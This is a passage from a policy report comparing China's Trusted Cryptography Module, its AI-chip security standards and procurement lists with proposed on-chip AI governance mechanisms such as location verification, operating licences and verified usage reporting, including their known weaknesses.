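The same openness allowed weak algorithms, which Germany also criticised. The draft still permitted SHA-1, which the German comments describe as broken for years, and it set no minimum length for keys in the RSA public-key system. It only discouraged short ones, so that older keys would keep working. With a weak hash function such as SHA-1, an attacker may be able to construct two programs with the same hash, get the harmless one approved, and run the other without changing the register's value. A list of permitted algorithms would reduce this risk, but countries would then have to agree on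 whose algorithms to include.

### What the 2015 vote showed

In June 2015 the Trusted Computing Group (2015) announced that TPM 2.0 had passed its final ballot. The group listed 23 countries that had voted to approve the standard, including Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia and the United States. Germany was not among them, but the list does not show whether it voted against the standard or abstained.

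Germany could not have blocked the standard alone. According to the foreword to the 2009 edition, a standard needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that cast a vote. If the TCG's list is complete, the draft would still have passed with seven votes against (23 of 30 is 77%) but not with eight (23 of 31 is 74%), so Germany would have needed seven other national bodies to vote against it.

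The votes came from national standards bodies, some of which, including the German and American ones, are private organisations. Microsoft's headline nevertheless presented the result as recognition by governments. A vote for an international standard does not oblige a country to buy or admit products that follow it. China approved TPM 2.0 while keeping domestic rules that favoured its own security chips and ciphers. It may have accepted the text because the text allowed Chinese algorithms, but its vote is not evidence that it trusted TPMs made by foreign companies. How China voted on the 2009 edition is unclear, so the 2015 result does not establish that algorithm agility changed its position.

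Germany, by contrast, was not on the list, but the chip still reached German offices and homes because Windows 11 now officially requires TPM 2.0. A country's purchasing and import rules are therefore better evidence of whether it accepts a hardware mechanism than its vote on a standard.

ISO and IEC published the new edition in December 2015. The 2009 edition had missed its review, but in May 2021 they confirmed at least Part 2 of the new one, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module Library* (2015). A third edition is now in preparation. According to its project page, *Information technology*, the German standards institute DIN began work on the draft of Part 1 on 29 May 2026. ISO and IEC opened a 12-week ballot on Part 2 on 22 September 2026, which should close in mid-December.

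The published scope of the new Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted platform module library* still sets no required level of security. According to the scope, this "limits the guarantees" the standard can give but is needed to suit many kinds of device. Germany's complaint about the breadth of the 2015 edition therefore also applies to its planned successor.

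## China's own standards, from the Trusted Cryptography Module to AI chips

China voted for TPM 2.0 in 2015, but its domestic encryption rules determined which security chips companies could sell there. The oldest of these rules dates from October 1999, before the computer industry had published its first TPM specification.

### The encryption rules of 1999

The State Council, China's cabinet, regulated commercial cryptography through permits. *People's Republic of China* (Koops, 2013), an entry in a survey of the world's encryption laws, lists the main provisions. Importers needed a licence, only designated manufacturers could make encryption products, and nobody could distribute foreign ones. People and companies could use only products that a new State Encryption Management Commission had approved.

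Foreign companies in China could apply for permission to use their own products. Forney (2000), in *Foreigners Must Disclose Internet Secrets to Beijing Soon*, reported that they had until 31 January 2000 to register their encryption software. After that they had to name the employees who used it and give their e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and the location of their computers. On a strict reading, the ban on foreign products covered web browsers, Microsoft Outlook and much of the equipment that ran China's networks.

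The commission narrowed the rules within five months. Its March 2000 circular, described in *China Reverses Harsh Internet Rules, Easing Threat to Trade* (Forney, 2000), required a Chinese design only for specialised encryption products and excluded mobile phones, Windows and browsers. In it, the commission also stated that China would not introduce key escrow and that foreign businesses "do not need to be worried about this point". It referred to China's promises to foreign governments and to the rules of the World Trade Organization, which China was trying to join. Companies still had to register, though few had met the January deadline.

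According to *e-Commerce Laws in China and Hong Kong*, the rules still applied to hardware and software with encryption as a core function, and to the DES and RSA algorithms at any strength, but not to products that used encryption incidentally. Koops thought this concession covered only products from before 2000. But a testing laboratory was still describing the core-function test in 2015, and *China passes new cryptography law* (2019), by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, treated it as current, so the test probably remained in force.

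Ye writes in the South China Morning Post article *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* that China banned foreign TPM chips as far back as 1999. The order issued that year could not have singled out the TPM, which did not yet exist. The general rule on foreign encryption products later came to cover the TPM because encryption is its core function. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015), a presentation by two staff of the testing laboratory atsec, lists TPM chips alongside smart-card chips and USB tokens as products that nobody could sell or use in China without Chinese certification.

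### From a working group to a national standard

China designed its own security chip as an alternative to foreign TPMs, rather than going without one. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports that China formed a group on trusted-computing cryptography in 2006 and issued a specification for the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) in December 2007. The specification later became the national standard GB/T 29829, first published in 2013, with the current edition dating from 2022. The T marks a recommended standard, which a company may ignore unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

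SESEC gives two reasons for the project: security concerns and the wish for a technology with "independent intellectual property rights". The two are hard to separate, because a chip from a Chinese designer removes the need to trust a foreign one and also gives the designer a market.

Chinese companies kept taking part in the international work. *A New Type Trusted Platform Module*, a paper from Wuhan University's journal site, describes a Chinese chip that met both the TPM and the TCM standards. When the Trusted Computing Group announced its 2016 summit in Beijing, it said it had run a forum for Greater China since 2009. In May 2016 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, joined the group's board, where the Chinese computer maker Lenovo already had a seat. A company that sold computers in China and abroad had good reason to take part in both systems.

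### The TCM and the TPM, part by part

Both modules hold keys, record measurements of the software that has started, and sign reports for outsiders. The State Cryptography Administration, which took over from the commission of 1999, specifies the TCM in two industry standards. *Trusted Computing Interface Specification of Trusted Cryptography Module* (2020) lists the TCM's commands, and *Trusted Computing Functionality and Interface Specification of Cryptographic Support Platform* (2023) explains how the whole system uses it.

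| Part | TPM 2.0 | TCM |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Mostly international ones, with the SM algorithms as an option | SM2, SM3 and SM4 |
| Identity | An endorsement key unique to each chip | The same |
| Other keys | Identity keys for signing reports, and user keys | The same, plus a platform encryption key |
| Register update | Hash of the old value joined to the new measurement | The same formula, with SM3 |
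| Commands | Names such as TPM2_Startup | Names such as TCM2_Startup |
| State certification | Not part of the standard | Compulsory for sale in China under the old rules, and for some uses since |

The algorithms are the clearest difference. As Li and Liu explain, SM2 is a public-key system that uses elliptic curves and 256-bit private keys, and it competes with the international signature scheme ECDSA P-256. SM3 produces a 256-bit hash, like SHA-256. SM4 encrypts 128-bit blocks with a 128-bit key, like the widely used cipher AES-128. Since the sizes match, the case for the SM algorithms rests on who designed and approved them rather than on key length. China also published all three, so foreign cryptographers could look for weaknesses, which they could not do with Clipper's Skipjack before 1998.

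Different hash functions create extra work even when everything else is the same. The same boot loader gives one value in a TPM that uses SHA-256 and an unrelated value in a TCM. Checking both kinds of machine therefore requires two lists of correct values, which the software's publisher or someone else has to calculate and sign.

The commands are much closer to those of TPM 2.0. The 2020 standard covers sessions, objects, hierarchies, enhanced authorisation and protection against password guessing, as TPM 2.0 does. The TCM also has a platform domain with a control switch called phEnable, the same name TPM 2.0 uses. Germany had objected that this part of the TPM's design left some keys under the control of the firmware instead of the owner. China appears to have adopted the structure anyway.

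Key ownership also works much as it does in a TPM. The manufacturer generates the endorsement key, and "a trusted party" signs a certificate for it before anyone uses the machine. The platform's identity keys must be created inside the TCM. User keys may be created outside it and imported later, in which case someone else could hold a copy. Reading the registers requires no authorisation, but signing a report requires an identity key, which can be used only with authorisation. The owner can therefore refuse to sign, as with a TPM.

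Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The Strategy of TC 3.0*, present the TCM's Chinese algorithms and its "double-certificate structure" as innovations. For a buyer, the larger change is who vouches for the chip. A Chinese ministry that replaces a TPM with a TCM no longer relies on a foreign manufacturer's certificate or on ciphers that foreign agencies approved. But it still relies on a manufacturer and a certifier, and a user who distrusts the Chinese state gains nothing from the switch.

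### A controller that starts before the processor

On an ordinary computer with either module, the main processor starts first and runs a small program that takes the first measurement and sends it to the module. The 2023 TCM standard keeps this order. *A Novel Design of Trusted Platform Control Module*, another paper on Wuhan University's journal site, criticizes the TPM as a subordinate device whose first measuring program sits in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC, where an attacker might alter it. The paper proposes putting that program inside the security module and starting the module before the processor.

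The result is the trusted platform control module, or TPCM. Shen and colleagues place it at the centre of what they call Trusted Computing 3.0. In their history, the first generation dealt with faults and backups, and the second was the TPM. The third, which they compare to an immune system, checks and controls a machine while it runs. They say it is used in the control systems of the national power grid, but they do not report how many attacks it stops.

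Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* explains how the company built one into its Kunpeng servers. It uses the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that already handles a server's power and remote management. Starting the server goes like this:

1. The management controller receives power first and runs a fixed measuring program.
2. It measures the BIOS firmware and the boot loader, using a TCM chip for the cryptography.
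3. It compares the results with approved values before the main processor can run anything.
4. Once the operating system is running, an agent inside it keeps sending measurements to the controller.
5. If something does not match, the controller can stop a process, block a software module, disable processor cores or force the server to reboot.

The fifth step goes well beyond a TPM because the TPCM supervises the computer. IBM's David Safford had defended the early TPM in 2002 by pointing out that it did not do this. The TPCM's promoters advertise the supervision as its main improvement.

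Whether that takes control from the owner depends on who writes the rules. *Trusted Platform Control Module*, part of the documentation for the open-source operating system openEuler, describes a management centre that writes the protection policies, stores the approved values and delivers both to each server. A third-party vendor supplies the centre's software. The TPCM enforces the owner's own policy if the owner runs the centre, but anyone else running it has the technical means to use the TPCM as a kill switch. For cloud computing, Shen and colleagues envisage a "trusted third party" monitoring the system, which they say could be a government department that supervises the cloud or a certification centre.

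Much of the Western criticism of trusted computing concerned the power it gives others over a computer's owner. The engineers and vendors who have published the Chinese case for the TPCM treat such power as useful and focus on keeping it out of foreign hands. They do not speak for Chinese owners, who may not be content with it.

### How recommended standards became hard to avoid

The TCM was a recommended standard, but compulsory certification gave it force for most of its history. As Li and Liu described the system in 2015, a company that wanted to sell its own encryption product needed permission to manufacture, permission to sell and a certificate for the product. Getting all three took around six months. Officials reviewed the documents, and then a panel of eight to ten experts, at least half of them from outside the agency, examined the product over about four days.

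The product had to use China's commercial algorithms, and an ordinary chip that ran them in software did not qualify. Independent laboratories could not do the testing; the cryptography office tested the products and issued the certificates. Li and Liu also describe the office as a "market developer" that opened new markets for certified products and monitored their sales. These combined roles gave the office a reason to favour domestic products even where a foreign one was equally secure. In sectors such as banking, new equipment like payment terminals had to come from the certified list, which by then had 1,322 entries.

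In September 2017 the State Council abolished four of the permits, including those for foreign companies and individuals who used foreign encryption in China. In December the State Cryptography Administration's *Decision on Repealing and Amending Certain Administrative Provisions* (2017) repealed the detailed rules on selling and using encryption products and on their use by foreigners. The old regime had generally banned foreign products, according to Covington's *China Enacts Encryption Law* (2019), and a more selective law replaced it.

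That law took effect on 1 January 2020. China Daily's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) provides an English text. The law makes certification voluntary for most commercial cryptography. Products that concern national security or the public interest go into a catalogue, and companies may sell them only after the products pass testing. Import licences apply to a list of sensitive products, but not to cryptography in "mass consumption products". Officials may not require companies to hand over source code, a demand foreign suppliers had long feared. Norton Rose Fulbright, which advises foreign suppliers, welcomed the promise of equal treatment for foreign-owned firms.

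Restrictions remained for critical information infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids and telecoms networks whose failure would endanger the country. Where rules require commercial cryptography, operators must use it and have its use assessed. They face fines of up to 1 million yuan if they refuse to correct a failure. They also need a security review to buy products with encryption that may affect national security. The State Council's *Regulations on the Administration of Commercial Cryptography* (2023) revised the 1999 regulations to match the law. *Provisions on the Use of Commercial Cryptography in Critical Information Infrastructure* (2025), in force since August 2025, require the authorities for each sector to plan for the use of commercial cryptography and to report on progress every March.

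This arrangement makes a general ban on foreign encryption unnecessary. In a legal analysis for companies that use foreign encryption, Fu, Zhou and Tan warn that foreign products may fail the assessment because their algorithms usually do not match Chinese standards. They add that networks at the third security grade and above face similar requirements. A multinational can probably use foreign encryption for its internal messages, but a power company would have trouble doing so.

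### Where the standards gave way

The old rules caused problems for Chinese consumers in October 2021, when Microsoft released Windows 11, which required TPM 2.0. Ye reported that many people in China could not install it because their computers lacked the chip. One commenter on Weibo, a Chinese social network, complained that Dell had removed TPMs from the laptops it sold in China to comply with Chinese policy, and hoped for a special version of Windows 11 for China.

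By then China no longer required permits for using foreign encryption, and the new law exempted consumer products from import licensing. Computer makers may have been slow to change their designs, or unsure whether a TPM inside a laptop qualified for the exemption. Either way, a national rule had left Chinese buyers unable to meet Microsoft's requirement for a TPM, which a TCM did not satisfy.

Foreign suppliers won a clearer concession over office equipment. An early draft of GB/T 29244, a standard for printers, scanners and copiers, would have required a TCM. According to SESEC, the draft would also have kept foreign suppliers out of government procurement, and it stated that supplies of third-party technology must not be interrupted "due to political or diplomatic factors", which a Japanese or American manufacturer could hardly promise on behalf of its government.

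The drafters had dropped the last two provisions by 2023, and the argument then turned to the TCM. Foreign manufacturers complained that replacing the TPM in their more expensive machines would cost too much, and the version published in September 2024 made the TCM optional. SESEC concludes that foreign companies can now follow the standard without facing a trade barrier. That is true of the text, but a government buyer can still require the TCM in a contract.

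China pressed much harder with WAPI, its security standard for wireless networks, but achieved less abroad. In 2003 it announced that wireless equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI. The cipher was secret at the time, and foreign manufacturers would have had to work with designated Chinese companies to get it. The US government objected, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. China then submitted WAPI to ISO, whose members rejected it in 2006 in favour of the security standard from IEEE, the engineering association that writes the technical standards for Wi-Fi. In 2013 Koops thought that China still seemed to require WAPI in wireless encryption products at home and to insist that manufacturers disable AES.

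China published the WAPI cipher in 2006, and it later became SM4. It had failed to enter the wireless standard as part of WAPI, but nine years later it entered TPM 2.0 as an option. Several differences could explain why the outcomes differed. Adopting WAPI required other countries to accept a whole protocol, while the TPM's designers only had to allow another algorithm in a standard that already allowed many. A wireless device also has to work with networks everywhere, so a separate national system inconveniences travellers, whereas a security chip can follow local rules without affecting machines elsewhere. The Chinese algorithms were also public by 2015. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but in both China kept its own system at home regardless of what ISO decided.

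### A security specification for AI chips

China began applying the same tools to AI chips in late 2025. That November, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Reuters relied on its sources' description of official guidance, not on a published regulation, so the guidance's exact scope and exceptions are uncertain.

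Technical requirements followed within weeks. The Cyber Security Association of China's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025) appeared on 28 November and took effect six months later. It is an association standard rather than a national one. The 23 organisations that drafted it are all Chinese and include Huawei, Alibaba's chip company T-Head, the chip designer Cambricon and several large users of AI chips.

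On 12 January 2026 the national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260) adopted a practice guide on the same subject. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of technology policy, lists the same seven areas of security and says the guide divides its requirements into basic and enhanced levels. The association standard similarly separates what a chip must do from what it should do, so it probably gives a good idea of the guide's content, though the two texts may classify particular items differently.

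| Area | Required by the association standard | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A unique identifier | An identity certificate from a hardware root of trust; resistance to two kinds of physical attack |
| Interfaces | Debugging ports that can close and that check who is using them; no way around the protections to internal memory | None |
| Firmware | No serious flaw that has been public for over six months; backup and recovery; checks on updates; no return to older versions | Checks at start-up; protection of the start-up firmware while the chip runs |
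| Secure storage | Protected space on the chip for keys | None |
| Cryptography | At least level 1 of the Chinese standard for security chips | None |
| Fault detection | Alarms or logs for power loss, broken links and damaged firmware | None |
| Data protection | None | A built-in root key; encryption of models and data; a protected area for running them |

Of the 19 items in the standard, 11 are compulsory and 8 are recommended. Most of them protect the chip's operator against intruders. None makes the chip report its location, obtain an operating licence or accept a shutdown order from outside, so the standard does not set up the kind of on-chip governance described in the American proposals.

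The compulsory identifier is weaker than it looks, because a tester may accept the manufacturer's documents as proof of it or read the number with a command. Like Intel's Pentium III serial number, which China told its manufacturers to disable in 1999, it need not come with a signature. The recommended identity certificate would be much stronger, because a remote party could verify it cryptographically. But the test checks only that the certificate is valid and does not require the signed firmware report that full remote attestation would need.

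The ban on routes around the chip's protections comes closest to a rule against backdoors. Testers scan the chip for interfaces and try to use them to reach its data without permission. This should catch a forgotten debugging port, but it is less likely to catch a function its designer deliberately hid, because testers can only try the interfaces they find.

The rule against returning to older firmware stops an attacker from reinstalling a version with a known flaw. It also stops an owner from undoing an update, so whoever signs the firmware could add a function that the owner cannot remove by reinstalling an earlier version. The standard requires a check that each update comes from a genuine source, but does not specify who that source should be.

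The cryptography item is probably the hardest for a foreign supplier to meet. The manufacturer has to show a certificate from the state's testing centre for commercial cryptography. If the centre still requires Chinese algorithms, as it did when Li and Liu described the system, NVIDIA could not pass with its existing security design, however good it was. The company would need to add the SM algorithms and submit the chip for Chinese testing. The physical attack tests would then be optional. They are demanding, with at least 100,000 measurements of power use or electromagnetic emissions and at least 10,000 attempts to disrupt the start-up checks.

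### The "secure and reliable" list

Procurement lists have a more direct effect on sales. They are part of Xinchuang (short for "information technology application innovation"), a campaign to replace foreign hardware and software in government and other sensitive systems. Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement* reports that the authorities added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to a Xinchuang procurement list in December 2025.

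A second mechanism, the "secure and reliable" assessment, had covered processors, operating systems and databases since December 2023. On 26 May 2026 the two state centres that run it added a category for AI training and inference chips. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) identifies the official notice as announcement No. 2 of the year. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026), a summary of the centres' statement, names the seven successful manufacturers, all Chinese: Huawei, T-Head, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. Nine of their chips passed, including Huawei's Ascend 910.

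Certification lasts three years. According to a South China Morning Post report reprinted in World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*, many regard the list as the definitive catalogue for party and government offices and central state-owned companies. The report adds that manufacturers choose whether to submit a chip, and that each chip must pass a set of tests called Anke V3.0. The association's standard took effect two days after the announcement, so a chip's place on the list does not show that it meets the standard.

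Cambricon and the Baidu-backed chip company Kunlunxin were missing from the security list. Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*, notes that Cambricon is often called "China's Nvidia". Submission is voluntary, so Cambricon's absence does not prove that it failed. The company had helped to draft the association's standard and appeared on the December procurement list, so official distrust is an unlikely explanation. An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that a company without a certificate could lose some Xinchuang business.

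Four days before the announcement, a spokesman for China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had said the agency was guiding Chinese AI models to work better with Chinese chips. A weekly bulletin from a Chinese research centre on industrial control security (2026) reproduces the statement, which also calls for AI development to remain "autonomous and controllable". Such guidance encourages companies to switch to Chinese chips but does not forbid them from buying foreign ones.

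### Buying from NVIDIA at the same time

China also let some companies buy American chips while it was building these lists. In December 2025 the US government decided to allow NVIDIA to sell its H200 to China, a more powerful chip than those it had previously permitted. NVIDIA hoped to deliver the first ones before the Lunar New Year, but at the end of December it was still waiting for Chinese approval. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese authorities had approved a first batch of purchases by large internet companies.

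This fits the limits of the certification system. The South China Morning Post expected the "secure and reliable" list to matter most for the state and state-owned companies. Cloud providers make up the larger commercial market, and they choose chips mainly for availability, performance, software compatibility and cost. Domestic chips were also in short supply. In April 2026, JPMorgan described manufacturing capacity as a major bottleneck and noted that some Chinese suppliers were selling from existing stock.

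The approvals are therefore poor evidence that China had come to trust NVIDIA's hardware. They show that the authorities would accept the risk for some commercial buyers while Chinese manufacturers could not meet demand. The government also decided on each purchase separately, so it could still refuse later ones.

### Three motives

Fear of foreign access, support for Chinese industry and American export controls help to explain different parts of China's policy.

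Fear of foreign access has been a motive since the TCM, which SESEC attributes partly to security concerns. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over suspected tracking functions in its chips. This fear explains the strict rules in government offices and critical infrastructure well, but it explains the H200 approvals less well, unless the authorities think an internet company's data centre is much less sensitive than a ministry's. It is also not a general objection to government access. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) notes that China's own Cybersecurity Law contains a provision on decryption, which the Chinese press has defended by pointing to similar laws in Britain and Australia.

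The evidence is most explicit for industrial policy. The TCM project sought Chinese intellectual property from the start, and the cryptography office was responsible for developing the market for the products it certified. By 2016, according to Shen and colleagues, an alliance to promote the Chinese approach had more than 180 members. A government that cared only about security could have certified a foreign chip after a thorough inspection. But inspection has limits, as the test for hidden interfaces shows, so preferring Chinese suppliers can also be a sincere security measure.

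China began work on the TCM about 16 years before the American export controls of 2022 on advanced AI chips, so those controls cannot explain it, but they do help to explain the urgency over AI chips. A buyer who might lose access to foreign chips has reason to develop a domestic source, even if the foreign chips are better and contain no hidden functions. The abandoned clause about political interruptions in the draft standard for office equipment reflected this worry. Removing every suspicious function from American chips would not resolve it, because the US government could still block their export.

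### How far the TCM pattern is repeating

China is promoting its own AI chips in much the same way as it promoted the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). It writes recommended standards with Chinese companies, ties them to state certification of cryptography, and uses public purchasing to create demand. Foreign products lose the most sensitive customers first but keep some of the commercial market. In both cases, the official documents matter less than how buyers respond to them. No list published so far amounts to a general ban on foreign AI chips.

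The products are very different, however. A TPM is a cheap part, and a Chinese company could reproduce its functions with other algorithms. An AI chip is the main expense in a data centre, and replacing it can mean rewriting software and accepting lower performance. The trade conflict has also changed. Chinese rules hindered American companies that wanted to sell TPMs in China, whereas both governments now restrict the sale of AI chips.

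AI chips also have no counterpart yet to the compromise in TPM 2.0, where one international standard allowed Chinese algorithms. The AI-chip specification sets a national baseline for security but does not define a common way for Chinese and foreign chips to prove facts to each other's governments. An American chip with an SM2 signature might satisfy part of the cryptography requirement, but it would not protect a Chinese buyer from an export ban.

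Foreign manufacturers of office equipment won their concession while Chinese customers still wanted their machines. NVIDIA's position in China similarly depends on demand that local suppliers cannot yet meet. JPMorgan expected significant shipments of domestic chips to begin in the second half of 2026. If those shipments grow fast enough, the government could extend the rules for state buyers to commercial buyers much more easily than it could have in January, when it approved the H200.

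## What on-chip AI governance mechanisms do, compared with Clipper and the TPM

China's specification for AI chips mostly protects a chip's operator against intruders. The main American and British proposals for on-chip governance are location verification, operating licences and verified reporting of use. Of these, location verification is the closest to deployment and gives outsiders the least power.

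### Location verification

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. O'Gara and colleagues describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. A landmark server, meaning a computer at a known place, connects to the chip over the internet and sends it an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the round trip took.
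4. Other landmarks do the same, and the verifier combines their results to find the region where the chip must be.

Since the signal had to travel both ways, the time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. A chip that close to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. The check is much harder near a border. To show that its chips are outside China, a data centre 150 km from China would need a server right beside it and a reply within 1.5 milliseconds.

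An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. Suppose a smuggler moves the chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, and leaves an ordinary computer behind to receive the messages. That computer does not have the chip's key, so it must forward each number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, a round trip of at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. The smuggler cannot prepare the answer in advance because the number is unpredictable. Network congestion and the chip's signing time only add to the delay.

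A slow reply therefore does not by itself show where a chip is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. This would stop smugglers from using delays to conceal a chip's location, but it would also put honest owners with poor connections under suspicion.

The limit is only as reliable as the speed in the formula. Radio signals travel through air and space at about 300,000 km per second, so a strict check has to use that figure, and a 10-millisecond reply then means a limit of 1,500 km instead of 1,000. Because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, many methods instead estimate distance from typical delays, which gives a smaller region but a weaker guarantee. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an adversary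 could beat such estimates with "dark fibre", private cable that avoids the usual congestion and detours. If the verifier assumes 50 km of distance for each millisecond, a chip 900 km away that answers over private fibre in 10 milliseconds will appear to be only 500 km away, though it will still be within the strict limit of 1,500 km.

The same study compares this approach with two more familiar ones.

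| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, and reception indoors may be poor |
| Nearby networks, such as phone masts and Wi-Fi | 50 to 500 metres | Depends on insecure public infrastructure |
| Reply times | 10 to 1,000 km | Imprecise, and needs a network of secure servers |

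IAPS estimates that a software-only system based on reply times would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, says they are accurate to about 50 miles (80 km), near the most accurate end of the range in the table. It also reports working prototypes on NVIDIA's H100.

The verifier learns roughly where the chip is and that it is switched on and connected. The reply contains nothing about the user's work. IAPS also stresses that the method lets owners prove where their chips are without letting anyone monitor them unilaterally. That is true of the technology, though enforcement would require some penalty for owners whose chips don't reply.

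The most serious technical weakness is that someone could extract the chip's private key and load it into a device near the landmark. That device would answer promptly while the real chip worked elsewhere. In principle, one such device could hold the keys of many smuggled chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

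Attackers could also tamper with a landmark's clock or flood the server with traffic until it stopped working. Using many landmarks helps, and some published protocols still give a correct answer when an attacker controls a fraction of them.

Other gaps don't involve hacking. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that reply times reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location doesn't show who is using a chip. A processor in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also calls tracking infeasible at scale, which is hard to reconcile with IAPS's cost estimate, but its point about users is correct. A location check can expose smuggling, but it cannot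 detect a Chinese customer renting a chip that never left its approved building.

### Location checks against inspections

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of the options in 2026. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that they had assessed five methods: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management software and geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation based on reply times met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

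The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than reply-time checks in any of them. This strongly supports the cheaper method within the range of assumptions they tried, but it does not show how much smuggling the checks would stop. Feldgoise said that reply-time checks have serious limitations and that nobody can know how many smugglers they would deter. He recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Avellar similarly favors using reply times for initial detection and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

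The benefit also depends on how much smuggling there is. CSET's study cites the estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips but did not produce it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures computing power rather than chips, and estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these. Feldgoise said it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. Epoch's documented cases imply a total of about 600,000 if half is hidden, which is close to its median, and about 3 million if 90% is hidden, which is far above its upper estimate.

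### Operating licences

An operating licence works like prepaid credit for computing. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip needs no permanent connection to the issuer:

1. The issuer writes a short file stating how much computing the chip may do, which chip the licence is for, and the licence's number in a rising sequence. It then signs the file with its private key.
2. The owner loads the file onto the chip.
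3. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory. It also checks that the file contains its own device number and that the licence is newer than the last one it accepted.
4. A meter on the chip counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or slows until the owner loads a new licence.

The signature prevents forgery, the device number stops the owner from using one licence on several chips, and the sequence number stops anyone from reusing a licence.

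The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. One proposal is to count clock cycles instead, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because they are fairly easy to count and hard to falsify. A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second would need a licence for about 3.9 × 10^15 cycles to run continuously for 30 days.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which an expired licence cuts a chip's performance to 1% of normal, so a one-day job would take more than three months. Intel has already used the same basic idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

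The issuer can see which owners ask for renewals and roughly how quickly they use up their allowance, but not what they compute. Its power comes from being able to refuse a renewal.

An owner who wants to escape the licence could try to make the meter undercount, or to disable the circuit that slows the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack on chips that check signatures. The attacker briefly disturbs the voltage just as the chip checks a signature, and an unprotected chip may then accept a false one.

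In an earlier design, James Petrie proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block independently checks licences and controls a piece of circuitry the chip cannot work without, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against voltage attacks and monitoring of the chip's power use.

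Licences can also hurt honest owners. If an attack, a technical fault or a political dispute prevented the issuer from signing new licences, chips would stop one after another as their current ones ran out. Longer licences would give owners more time to deal with an interruption, but would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

### Verified reporting of use

The simplest kind of usage report is a signed count of the work a chip has done. A meter records the operations, a protected part of the chip signs the total, and a regulator checks the signature. The regulator learns how much the chip computed but does not see the model or its training data. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips. But their designers meant them for finding bugs, not for resisting a dishonest owner, so software can reach them through the firmware.

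Even if every chip counts its operations accurately, a company can understate the total by leaving out some chips' reports. Suppose it trains a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The total is about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just above the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and imposes extra duties. If the company submits reports with genuine signatures from only 9,000 of the chips, the reported total falls to about 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

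The regulator therefore also needs to know which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could identify each other cryptographically before exchanging data, and that encrypting the links between them would help control which chips can join a cluster. A few compromised chips could still pass results between clusters supposed to be separate. Developers can also split training across distant sites, which makes it harder to find all the chips involved. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

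Some rules depend on what kind of work chips do, not just how much. Software has learned to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That was in cooperative conditions, and Ansari found no systematic test against people who disguise their work, for example by adding irrelevant computations.

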